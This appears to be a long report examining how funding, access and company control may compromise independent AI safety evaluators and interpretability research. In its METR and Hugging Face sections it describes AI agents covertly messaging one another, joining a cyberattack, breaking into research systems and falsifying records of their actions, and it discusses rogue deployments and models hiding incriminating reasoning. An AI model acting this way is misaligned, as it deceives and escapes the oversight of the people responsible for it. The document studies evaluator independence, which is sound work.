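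Access also limits what evaluators can say outside their reports. METR asks its staff to base comments about AI companies only on public information, and to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to a certain ability. It also asks them not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because a listener could then work out by elimination which models they can access. These rules are sensible ways to protect secrets, but they also prevent some of the people who know most about unreleased models from warning anyone about them informally.

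### The Frontier Risk Report

The best-documented example of such a bargain is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.

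METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR told its supporters that deep access had let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. METR has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to see how anyone could have reached such a conclusion from public information.

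METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits to correct it or add information.

Each company could also withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the first piece of non-public information about itself. Suppose ten companies join a project like this and three have a serious problem. If two of those three withdraw, readers will see one problem among eight companies and conclude that the rate is about 13%, when it was 30% among the original ten. They can't correct for this because they don't know how many companies started. Nothing suggests that any company left METR's project, but the option may still have mattered, because METR knew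 that an unhappy company could leave and take all its information with it.

A company that stayed could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned these redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. METR did state that, apart from the redactions it mentioned, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can rely on that statement, but they can't use it to check METR's reasoning.

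METR says it accepted these terms because its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this reliance affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. For example, it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stands by its claims and conclusions.

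METR's two reasons for leaving out unflattering claims, that they were weak and beside the point, could simply describe good editing. The omissions would suggest bias if METR was slower to drop flattering claims of the same quality. METR gives these reasons while explaining how its relationships with companies affected its work, which suggests that it may have been stricter with unflattering claims. Someone with access to the private reports could check this by comparing what METR left out with what it kept.

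Readers probably lost more because METR avoided comparing the companies. If METR wrote that one unnamed company monitored its agents poorly, readers would suspect all four, and that company would have little reason to improve. Governments, customers and people deciding where to work would want to know which company it was. But if METR had planned to compare the companies, the one with the most to fear from a comparison might never have joined.

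A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR itself had provided most of the evidence for this. Its candour is not a sign that it is unusually compromised, because an evaluator that made the same concessions without disclosing them would look more independent.

### Earlier agreements

METR had worked under much tighter restrictions in 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude as part of a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. It signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. It couldn't train GPT-4 further to see what the model was capable of, and it never had access to the version that OpenAI released. METR later asked people not to describe these tests as audits.

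By the autumn of 2025 METR could publish its findings, but a company might still have the right to review them first. One example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that two of its models posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR broadly agreed but thought some of the arguments were overconfident. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing. According to METR, both sides understood that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions.

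METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its report. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An evaluator working only from public documents would not have received Anthropic's first answer and so could not have questioned it.

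An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 and 3. METR explains that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, though the lower counts alone could look like softening. So readers can't judge an evaluator's independence by counting its published criticisms, unless the evaluator also reports how many it started with and what happened to the rest.

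METR's checks on Anthropic's answers were limited. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, in case their accounts differed. Anthropic agreed and invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published.

### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

Companies also control how long a test lasts. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to NPR. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then received only four business days, spread over six calendar days. Its access to GPT-5.5 that April had been only slightly longer, at eight calendar days (SecureBio, 2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio helped to write, notes that evaluators often need at least 20 business days.

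In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Several testers may also have to share one connection to the model. The company caps usage, so they quickly reach the limit and can't run large tests before the launch.

A short test can mislead readers even if the evaluator is impartial. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the test caught 80% of those with a serious flaw, and a model with a clean report had an 8.7% chance of having one. Suppose that test took 20 days, and the team had the same chance each day of finding a flaw it had not yet found. In four days, the team would catch only about 28% of the flawed models. With the same rate of false alarms, the chance of a serious flaw after a clean report would rise to 26%. That is higher than the 21% in the example where evaluators had all 20 days but softened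 half their adverse reports.

Real teams probably look for the most obvious flaws first, so they would catch more than 28% in four days. SecureBio also chose to test fewer things instead of rushing through everything, and it disclosed how little time it had. Readers can allow for the limited testing if they see that disclosure, but not if they see only a sentence in a system card saying that outside experts tested the model.

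The companies are racing one another to release models, and every extra week of testing delays a launch, so they may set these deadlines without wishing to hide anything. But an evaluator who thinks the time is too short can't do much about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. If SecureBio had refused the four-day deadline, OpenAI could have released Astra without its results.

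Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why tests are short and access is limited. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, wants evaluators to test models during training instead of right before release, because a model that works against its developers could do harm long before the public can use it. Evaluators would then be under less pressure from launch dates, but they would need even more of the company's cooperation.

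An evaluator can sometimes publish an unflattering result and keep its access. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio lets companies read its reports in advance and point out confidential business information, but it doesn't let them remove unfavourable results. In the same report, SecureBio thanks OpenAI "for the opportunity" to test the model and says it looks forward to more work with AI companies. OpenAI still chose SecureBio to test Astra, so the low refusal rate evidently didn't end the relationship. However, SecureBio measured that rate after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of customers, so the result couldn't have delayed that release.

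### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that an evaluator who depends on access can publish something damaging. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents learned to falsify the records of what they had done.

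According to Defense One (2026), the attack was far more sophisticated than people had realised, and the report alarmed experts. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" that same week in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR took no fee for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

OpenAI had a lot of control over what the investigators looked at. It chose the dates they would cover and agreed with them on seven questions. OpenAI itself added one of these, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The answer could have shifted some of the blame from the company's model to the test.

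The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much the agents had damaged security, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. They also didn't examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. So the public learned much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's managers did.

OpenAI itself disclosed some of that on the same day. The company said in its technical report that it hadn't known about the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also admitted that its models had broken into parts of its own research infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their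 remit.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public from METR's report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, saying it needed to protect its intellectual property. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. A year earlier, METR had said that Anthropic's review led to no changes in tone.

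Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say this affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions. Wanting to protect future investigations is a more admirable motive than wanting more business, but it could soften a report in much the same way. It may even be harder to resist, because an investigator can sincerely believe that a gentler report will make the world safer.

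The investigators did push back over the evidence they were given. OpenAI first selected about 80 records of individual agents to give them, then provided about 200 more. On 3 August they asked for a much broader set, but said they would go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI took that option, saying that collecting everything would take much longer.

The investigators then took a random sample of 100 of the agents' messages to see how much they were missing. Of the 15 that concerned the attack, they could initially trace only three to an agent in their records. OpenAI repeated the check with a bigger sample and estimated that the investigators had about 30% of the relevant activity. It invited them back and supplied about 1,200 records, some of which they already had. They learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some records of their own commands.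 If METR had published the report in early August, it might have lacked one of its most worrying findings.

OpenAI deserves credit for providing this evidence, and the investigators thank its staff for being forthcoming. METR's freedom to describe gaps in the data may also have helped, because a report openly based on a minority of the evidence would have done less to restore trust in OpenAI. But the company still had to agree to each extension.

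This case is a weaker test of independence than a problem known only to OpenAI would be, because the scandal was already public. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July, and OpenAI described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August. OpenAI could expect journalists to keep asking questions, so it stood to gain from a credible outside account.

The *Frontier Risk Report* came closer to that. Two months before the attack, and without a scandal to prompt it, METR warned that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments. But the warning applied to the industry in general, and no single company had to respond to it.

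### Is access itself a conflict of interest?

Academics who study social media have had similar problems. Michael Wagner was the outside observer of the research that Meta and academics carried out on the 2020 US election. In *Science* in 2023, he called the arrangement "independence by permission". He thought the research was trustworthy but didn't recommend the arrangement as a model.

Researchers can control the text of a paper without controlling what they are studying. Meta's temporary measures against harmful content, for example, could have affected the election results whatever the academics wrote about them. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't run their own tests on the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had to ask the company for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

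Ryan Greenblatt, one of those investigators, discussed the problem online while Anthropic was giving him access to its internal models as an outsider. Another participant suggested that people who want access to a company's models have a reason to criticise the company less. Greenblatt agreed that any research that depends on access has this drawback, and thought it would be worth looking for ways to reduce it.

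He still wanted companies to give outsiders the same access as employees. Some safety research needs that access, and he argued that people could then do this research without taking a job at the company and coming under its influence. He thought this was especially important for researchers who might later become evaluators. The other participant replied that most of the conflict of interest would remain, because a researcher who enjoys special access and gets to know the staff will probably want that access again.

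Greenblatt disagreed because outsiders aren't employees and don't own shares in the company. They didn't settle this, partly because they were relying on intuition and partly because they may have meant different things by words like "most" and "substantial".

How much an outsider could lose depends on what else they could work on. An employee who upsets the company could lose a salary and perhaps a million dollars in shares. An academic who loses access to one company's models can often study another company's, or a model that anyone can download, so the loss would be annoying but probably wouldn't end their career. Greenblatt seems right about researchers like this. But METR specialises in assessing the leading companies' newest models and would have far less to do if those companies stopped cooperating, so losing access could be almost as serious for METR as losing a job is for an employee.

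Evaluators have some bargaining power, because a company can't vouch for itself. In September 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. The pledge should increase demand for evaluators, but a company can keep it by hiring any of them, so it does little to protect an evaluator from being replaced by a more agreeable one.

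Greenblatt's behaviour suggests that access doesn't silence everyone. He wrote his proposal against hard-to-monitor model designs the same summer he worked on OpenAI's premises. He was already well known and had a job at Redwood Research, so annoying a company was probably less risky for him than for a junior researcher hoping for a first invitation.

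## Does it matter who pays the outside evaluator?

METR doesn't charge the companies but still needs their goodwill, so refusing money isn't enough to make an evaluator fully independent. Refusing it removes one reason to judge a company leniently, but someone else then has to pay the staff, and evaluators disagree about whether that is practical.

| | Who pays for its assessments | Main safeguard | What still ties it to AI companies |
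|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | Takes no money from AI companies or their staff | Free computing and access to unreleased models |
| Apollo Research | Usually the party it works for, at a market rate | Refuses fees that depend on results, and recuses staff with a financial interest | The hope of repeat business |
| SecureBio | Sometimes the company, at cost | Refuses fees that depend on results, and discloses who paid | The hope of repeat business, a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, and donations from Anthropic staff |
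| Accenture | Anthropic | Can work for other AI companies too | A separate partnership to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses |

### Why their rules differ

Part of METR's job is to judge AI companies' arguments about the safety of their own models, and METR says its concern for independence limits whose money it can take. Its supporters include foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

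This rule makes hiring harder. METR wants researchers who could otherwise work at AI companies, so it has to raise enough money to compete with the companies' fast-rising pay. It has managed so far, and Protos reported in September 2026 that METR had announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. A less famous evaluator might not find such generous donors, and there might be far fewer evaluators if they all followed METR's rule.

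The free computing is harder to reconcile with METR's refusal of company money. OpenAI's contribution to the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, less than 1% of those new commitments, so METR could have paid for it. But METR also uses free computing for its other research and engineering, so the total may be much larger.

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge the people they work for, at least for now. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo wants evaluation to resemble larger, well-established industries, in which people charge a fair price for their work. Beyond these fees, Apollo won't accept grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This makes sense because a contract states what the company is buying, while a company can give a grant for any reason, including to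 reward a lenient report. In 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The rule on investments matters more now that Apollo can sell shares.

Apollo, SecureBio and OpenAI rule out fees that depend on the result, but the hope of being hired again can have much the same effect. Suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 a year from one AI company and has a 90% chance of keeping the contract each year. On average, the contract will last ten years and bring in $3 million. If an adverse report cuts the chance of renewal this year from 90% to 80%, the expected loss is a tenth of $3 million, or $300,000, which is as much as the evaluator would lose if the company withheld that year's fee because of the report.

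Nobody knows how much an adverse report affects an evaluator's chance of being hired again. Losing a client would matter less to an evaluator that could quickly find others, or one that charged only its costs and so had no profit to lose. SecureBio charges some companies only its costs, does other assessments for free, and says in every public report whether it was paid. But a fee that only covers costs still pays salaries, and the staff would need other work if the company left.

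### Accenture and Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would pay Accenture to supply embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists their tasks as testing models and their safeguards, and assessing alignment. The evaluators will also be able to follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and releases models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

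According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic decided to pay its outside evaluator directly because the work was so important and urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a central pool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that it was odd for a company to criticise its own arrangement in the announcement. Still, Anthropic could reasonably argue that it would have no embedded evaluators while it waited for a better system.

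Accenture's commercial partnership with Anthropic is harder to justify on grounds of urgency. Anthropic says Accenture's experience of helping businesses use AI will improve its evaluations, which may be true. But Accenture also earns money from that work, and businesses are less likely to buy Anthropic's tools if Accenture's evaluators report that the tools are unsafe. NPR found that the companies' press releases didn't address this conflict.

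On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about embedded evaluators. They said that AI companies shouldn't own or govern these evaluators, that payment shouldn't depend on the findings, and that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with AI companies. Accenture seems to fail the last condition, unless its partnership with Anthropic is too small to count as significant.

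The deal isn't exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture can evaluate other companies' models and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. But Accenture has to earn back its investment of at least $1 billion. Its most obvious customers are AI companies, which may avoid an evaluator known for harsh reports.

Anthropic has also given access to an evaluator it doesn't pay. METR was to use its own funds for any embedded work, and in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal systems similar to what employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). If METR and Accenture separately assessed the same safety practice and published their conclusions, readers could see which was harsher. One comparison wouldn't prove much, because the two also differ in expertise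 and culture. But it would be easier to arrange than an experiment, since both evaluators would already have access.

### A pending grant and a critical report

SecureBio has two divisions. One tests AI models, and the other, Detection, tries to spot new outbreaks early by sequencing genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. In May 2025 someone at Detection began talking to a member of OpenAI's national security policy staff, who was thinking about how to prepare for AI models that could help attackers cause a pandemic. Colleagues at SecureBio suggested that OpenAI might start by not making such models.

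The OpenAI official later moved to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company and has almost the same board as the company. The talks continued there, and the foundation gave Detection $17.2 million.

In April 2026, while the foundation was still deciding on the grant, SecureBio's AI division was evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The division's leaders knew that Detection had been working towards the grant for months and had received very encouraging signals but no answer. OpenAI was also covering the costs of the evaluation.

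The AI division published its criticisms anyway. The most serious was that in several tests GPT-5.5 seemed to refuse a dangerous question but then gave the user the information by solving a closely related problem. Counting only apparent refusals would have made the model look much safer than it was.

SecureBio had taken some precautions. The two divisions had separate leaders, budgets and deliverables, and the grant gave neither OpenAI nor the foundation any formal control over what SecureBio's staff could say about a model. The foundation itself had wanted to check that SecureBio's policies were strong enough. But the AI division's leaders still knew what was at stake, so the case was a test of whether they would resist the pressure.

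SecureBio's AI division published a serious finding while a large grant was pending, which counts against the idea that such a grant always buys silence. But the details about the grant come from the SecureBio employee who negotiated it, and no outsider has compared drafts of the evaluation to see whether its tone changed. No one can know what the division would have written if no grant had been pending.

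One candid report is also weak evidence about how often evaluators soften their findings. An evaluator that softens half of its adverse reports still publishes the other half in full, so one that never softens them is only twice as likely to publish a given adverse report candidly. The evidence may be even weaker than this suggests, because evaluators are more likely to describe the times they resisted pressure than the times they gave in.

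The employee who negotiated the grant was more worried that SecureBio might gradually become too generous to OpenAI without anyone asking it to, which is much the same process as Moore and colleagues' "moral seduction". SecureBio could also become too harsh in trying to prove its independence. The employee promised to speak out if anyone used Detection's funding to pressure the AI division, and to resign if necessary. The promise might deter open pressure, but it wouldn't help with a drift that nobody notices.

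Evaluation fees may create a more serious conflict of interest than the grant, even if the sums are smaller, because they go straight to the people who write the report. The grant went to a division that doesn't test AI models.

A company can also benefit from a grant that doesn't affect the research findings. OpenAI might cite the foundation's support for outbreak detection when critics ask whether it is doing enough about biological weapons. If that helped OpenAI avoid more costly safety measures, the grant could do some harm even though the research was useful. This was the SecureBio employee's biggest concern about accepting the money, though they thought the benefits were much larger.

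### The FrontierMath dispute

SecureBio's readers could at least find out who paid for the evaluation of GPT-5.5. But many of the people who helped write FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, didn't know who was paying for it.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies progress in AI, presented its math benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support that day in a revised version of its paper. In January 2025 someone complained in an online post that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

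Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. It had told only some of them that an AI company was providing funding, and it hadn't named the company. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

The problem here was a lack of disclosure rather than a softened report. OpenAI had run the test on o3 itself, using questions and answers it had paid for and could read. It may well have kept its promise not to train on them, but people who saw the score in December could not judge how much to trust that promise because they didn't know OpenAI had the answers. Some of the mathematicians might also have refused to help if they had known they were working for an AI company.

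Epoch promised to tell future contributors from the start who was funding a project, who could see the data and how they would use it. It also prepared about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, to check the company's results. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. By publishing this score, Epoch showed that it was willing to embarrass a company that had paid it. OpenAI hadn't necessarily cheated, because it had tested a different version in December and may have let that version use more computing power.

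The new disclosure rules would let readers and contributors judge a tie for themselves, but Epoch still needs funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the source of every donation of $70,000 or more. Between March 2025 and October 2026, these included about $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving, of which $70,000 was for FrontierMath. Coefficient Giving grew out of a fortune that includes a large stake in Anthropic, though it is not an AI company itself.

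### Donors who own company shares

An evaluator funded by a donor who owns Anthropic shares might reduce its own future funding if it harms Anthropic, but the direct effect is probably small. Suppose a foundation has $20 billion, including $8 billion in Anthropic shares, and gives an evaluator $10 million a year. If the evaluator publishes a finding that lowers the share price by 2%, the foundation loses $160 million, or 0.8% of its wealth. If the foundation then cut all its grants by the same percentage, the evaluator would lose $80,000 a year.

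It would matter much more if the foundation took offence and stopped the grant. Even a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing $10 million would cost the evaluator $100,000 on average. The foundation might also prefer groups that share its view of Anthropic, without thinking about the share price, which would be the kind of selection Holman and Bruner described.

Evaluators are especially vulnerable to such decisions if they rely on a few large grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay based partly on tax filings, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from about $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The fall may look worse than it was, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024. The filing doesn't show that any donor was unhappy with its work.

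Donations from AI companies' employees raise a similar problem. METR used to be open to them, as long as they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can no longer accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through a charitable fund that formally makes the donation.

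SecureBio receives money from Anthropic employees and evaluates Anthropic's models. A complete ban on such donations would be expensive for many safety groups now that Anthropic's staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars to charity. It would also exclude donors who are critical of their employer. A reasonable compromise for groups that can't raise money as easily as METR might be to limit the percentage of an evaluator's budget that can come from any one company's staff, like METR's old rule but with a limit much lower than half.

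### The claims about METR's donors

Bass (2026) claimed in a viral September post that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". He argued that Dustin Moskovitz's foundation held more than $7 billion in Anthropic shares and funded the whole network of organisations around METR, so METR could not risk damaging Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some parts of Bass's argument are much better supported than others.

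| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A foundation linked to Moskovitz owns Anthropic shares | Moskovitz has said so himself |
| The shares are worth more than $7 billion | Forbes estimated that the stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth $7.7 billion in May 2026; it could be smaller |
| They make up most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, his foundation | Unverified; the latest available tax filing showed assets of $10.1 billion but did not name Anthropic |
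| Moskovitz's philanthropy funds METR | METR's predecessor reportedly received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022; METR's published list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but is incomplete |
| Anthropic pays METR | METR denies taking money from any AI company, but accepts free computing |
| The donors' shares have influenced METR's findings | Bass offered no direct evidence |

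METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and says in its conflict-of-interest policy that it tries to have many independent funders. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares didn't literally go to his organisation. The correction is important because Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are legally separate. But they are still financially connected, since Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's founding partner and a rise in the value of the shares could give both more to spend.

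A more direct link between an Anthropic investor and METR is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR names among its supporters. One of the fund's main backers is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, according to the company's announcement. That doesn't prove that he still owns shares or has ever tried to influence METR. But the tie is easier to document than the one Bass emphasised, and METR's ban on money from AI companies' employees doesn't cover their investors.

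Bass's claim that METR depends on Anthropic's survival is much weaker. METR has many donors with no obvious stake in Anthropic, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. Some of the money comes through pooled funds, so it is hard for outsiders to tell exactly who gave how much. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing the size of each large donation and asking its major donors whether they own shares in AI companies.

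METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of using AI to automate AI research and found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence. METR also reported that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It thought the company had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work.

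This was an adverse report about a named company, published four months before Bass's post. It can't rule out subtler bias, since METR might have been even more critical with different donors. But Bass's theory would be hard to disprove with any report, because he argues both that METR can't risk harming Anthropic and that alarm about AI benefits Anthropic by creating excitement about its models and support for regulation. Either a reassuring review or an alarming one would therefore fit the theory. To test it, critics would need to say in advance which findings would count against it.

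### Do grantees criticise AI companies?

Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is connected to Anthropic by marriage and now works there. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that he had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants since joining Anthropic. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy that many of its staff were involved in, or personally close to, organisations that benefited from its grants. It thought these connections could give staff useful information as well as create conflicts.

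Staff there once answered doubts about their grantees' independence by listing about 30 examples of staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies. Several grantees had signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, and several had helped to grade the companies for that year's AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, in which no company scored higher than a C. The list also included AI researcher Stephen Casper's critique of Anthropic's interpretability research.

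These examples show that people with this funding could criticise AI companies, including Anthropic, but not how common such criticism was, because the staff chose examples that supported their case and didn't count the grantees who had said nothing. The staff also had to withdraw two examples when it emerged that the journalists had not received the funding. Most of the criticism dates from 2024, before the foundation's Anthropic shares had risen so much in value.

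A better test would compare how often Coefficient Giving renewed grants to groups that had called for binding limits on AI companies with how often it renewed grants to similar groups that had not. Because it publishes many of its grants, outsiders could start this comparison without its help. They would still need to know which applicants it had rejected, since a funder that avoided critics from the beginning would have no grants to critics to renew or end.

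## Is interpretability research less exposed than evaluation?

A negative report from an evaluator can delay a launch. Few launches depend on interpretability research, so a company has less reason to care about its results. But some interpretability researchers now help decide whether a model is safe to release, and they may face the same pressure as evaluators.

### Five tests of exposure

Five questions help to show how exposed a piece of research is to bias from company money:

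1. Could a bad result delay a product?
2. Does the work need a model that the company hasn't released?
3. Can outsiders repeat it on open models, which anyone can download?
4. Does the company need the true answer for its own use?
5. Does the company gain if the field merely looks successful?

Research is more exposed to bias if a bad result would hurt sales, if the company controls access to the model, or if appearing to make progress helps the company's business. Bias is easier to catch when outsiders can repeat the work. A company also has a reason not to distort results when it needs them to be accurate, which may be why industry-funded animal studies of statins gave more cautious results than studies without industry funding.

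Nobody has measured how the four kinds of safety work differ in these ways. The ratings in the table are judgements based on how researchers do each kind of work and what companies use it for.

| | Evaluation | Interpretability | Alignment training | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could a bad result delay a product? | Yes, especially just before launch | Rarely, unless the company cites it as evidence of safety | Sometimes | Yes, and it could rule out a whole design |
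| Does it need an unreleased model? | Often | Usually not | Sometimes | Yes, if it concerns a new design |
| Can outsiders repeat it on open models? | They can repeat the method, but not the result for a closed model | Mostly | Partly, on smaller models | Partly |
| Does the company need the true answer? | Yes during training, less so at launch | Yes, to find and fix faults | Yes for behaviour that users notice, less so for hidden behaviour | Yes, if it relies on reading its models' reasoning |
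| Does it gain if the field looks successful? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overall exposure | High before launch | Low for basic research, high if it supports a release | Medium | Medium for existing models, high for planned designs |

One of the answers can outweigh the rest, so they don't add up to a score. If a bad result would postpone a major launch, the fact that outsiders could run the same test on a different model does little to reduce the risk of bias.

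### Google's negative results

Some of the best evidence that interpretability researchers can publish bad news comes from Google DeepMind. Its researchers had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, one of the field's most popular tools, but reported in 2025 that the results were disappointing.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. People can't read these lists because a single number rarely stands for a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to describe each list using a few entries from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the list from them. Researchers work out what an entry means by looking at the text that activates it. They hoped the entries would match the concepts the model itself uses.

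Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this helped with the practical job of spotting users who wanted help with something harmful. Using Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, they trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules). They then tried the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

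The team compared the autoencoders with a much simpler method called a linear probe, which doesn't use a dictionary. It multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The team thought that detectors based on a few dictionary entries might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because they would rely on real concepts rather than accidental patterns in the training data.

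Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt picked at random from that set, it would score the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. Detectors that used a single dictionary entry couldn't even fit the training data. Those that used about 20 entries could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

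The autoencoders also seemed to lose useful information. When the team applied a linear probe to the rebuilt lists instead of the originals, its score on the unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 after the extra training. The probe would then get about one pair in 20 or 25 wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 on the original lists.

The autoencoders did help check the data. They showed that only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a detector could have told them apart from the harmful ones by looking for question marks. The team fixed this and similar problems before the main comparison. The fixes also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understated the autoencoders' usefulness.

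Smith and colleagues decided to cut back their basic research on sparse autoencoders, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. This criticism applied to their own earlier work too, since they had released a set of autoencoders for other researchers to use. They did not call the tool useless, and accepted that one failed application proves little.

Their report was frank, but it probably didn't hurt Google. The company wasn't selling sparse autoencoders, and it had learned that a cheaper method worked better. Google also wanted to know whether the tool worked, so its interpretability researchers probably weren't under much pressure. The case therefore doesn't show that they could resist pressure from the company.

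The team published the results as informal notes because it didn't think they would make a good paper. So even if nobody wants to hide negative results, they may reach fewer readers than exciting ones.

### Can outsiders check the work?

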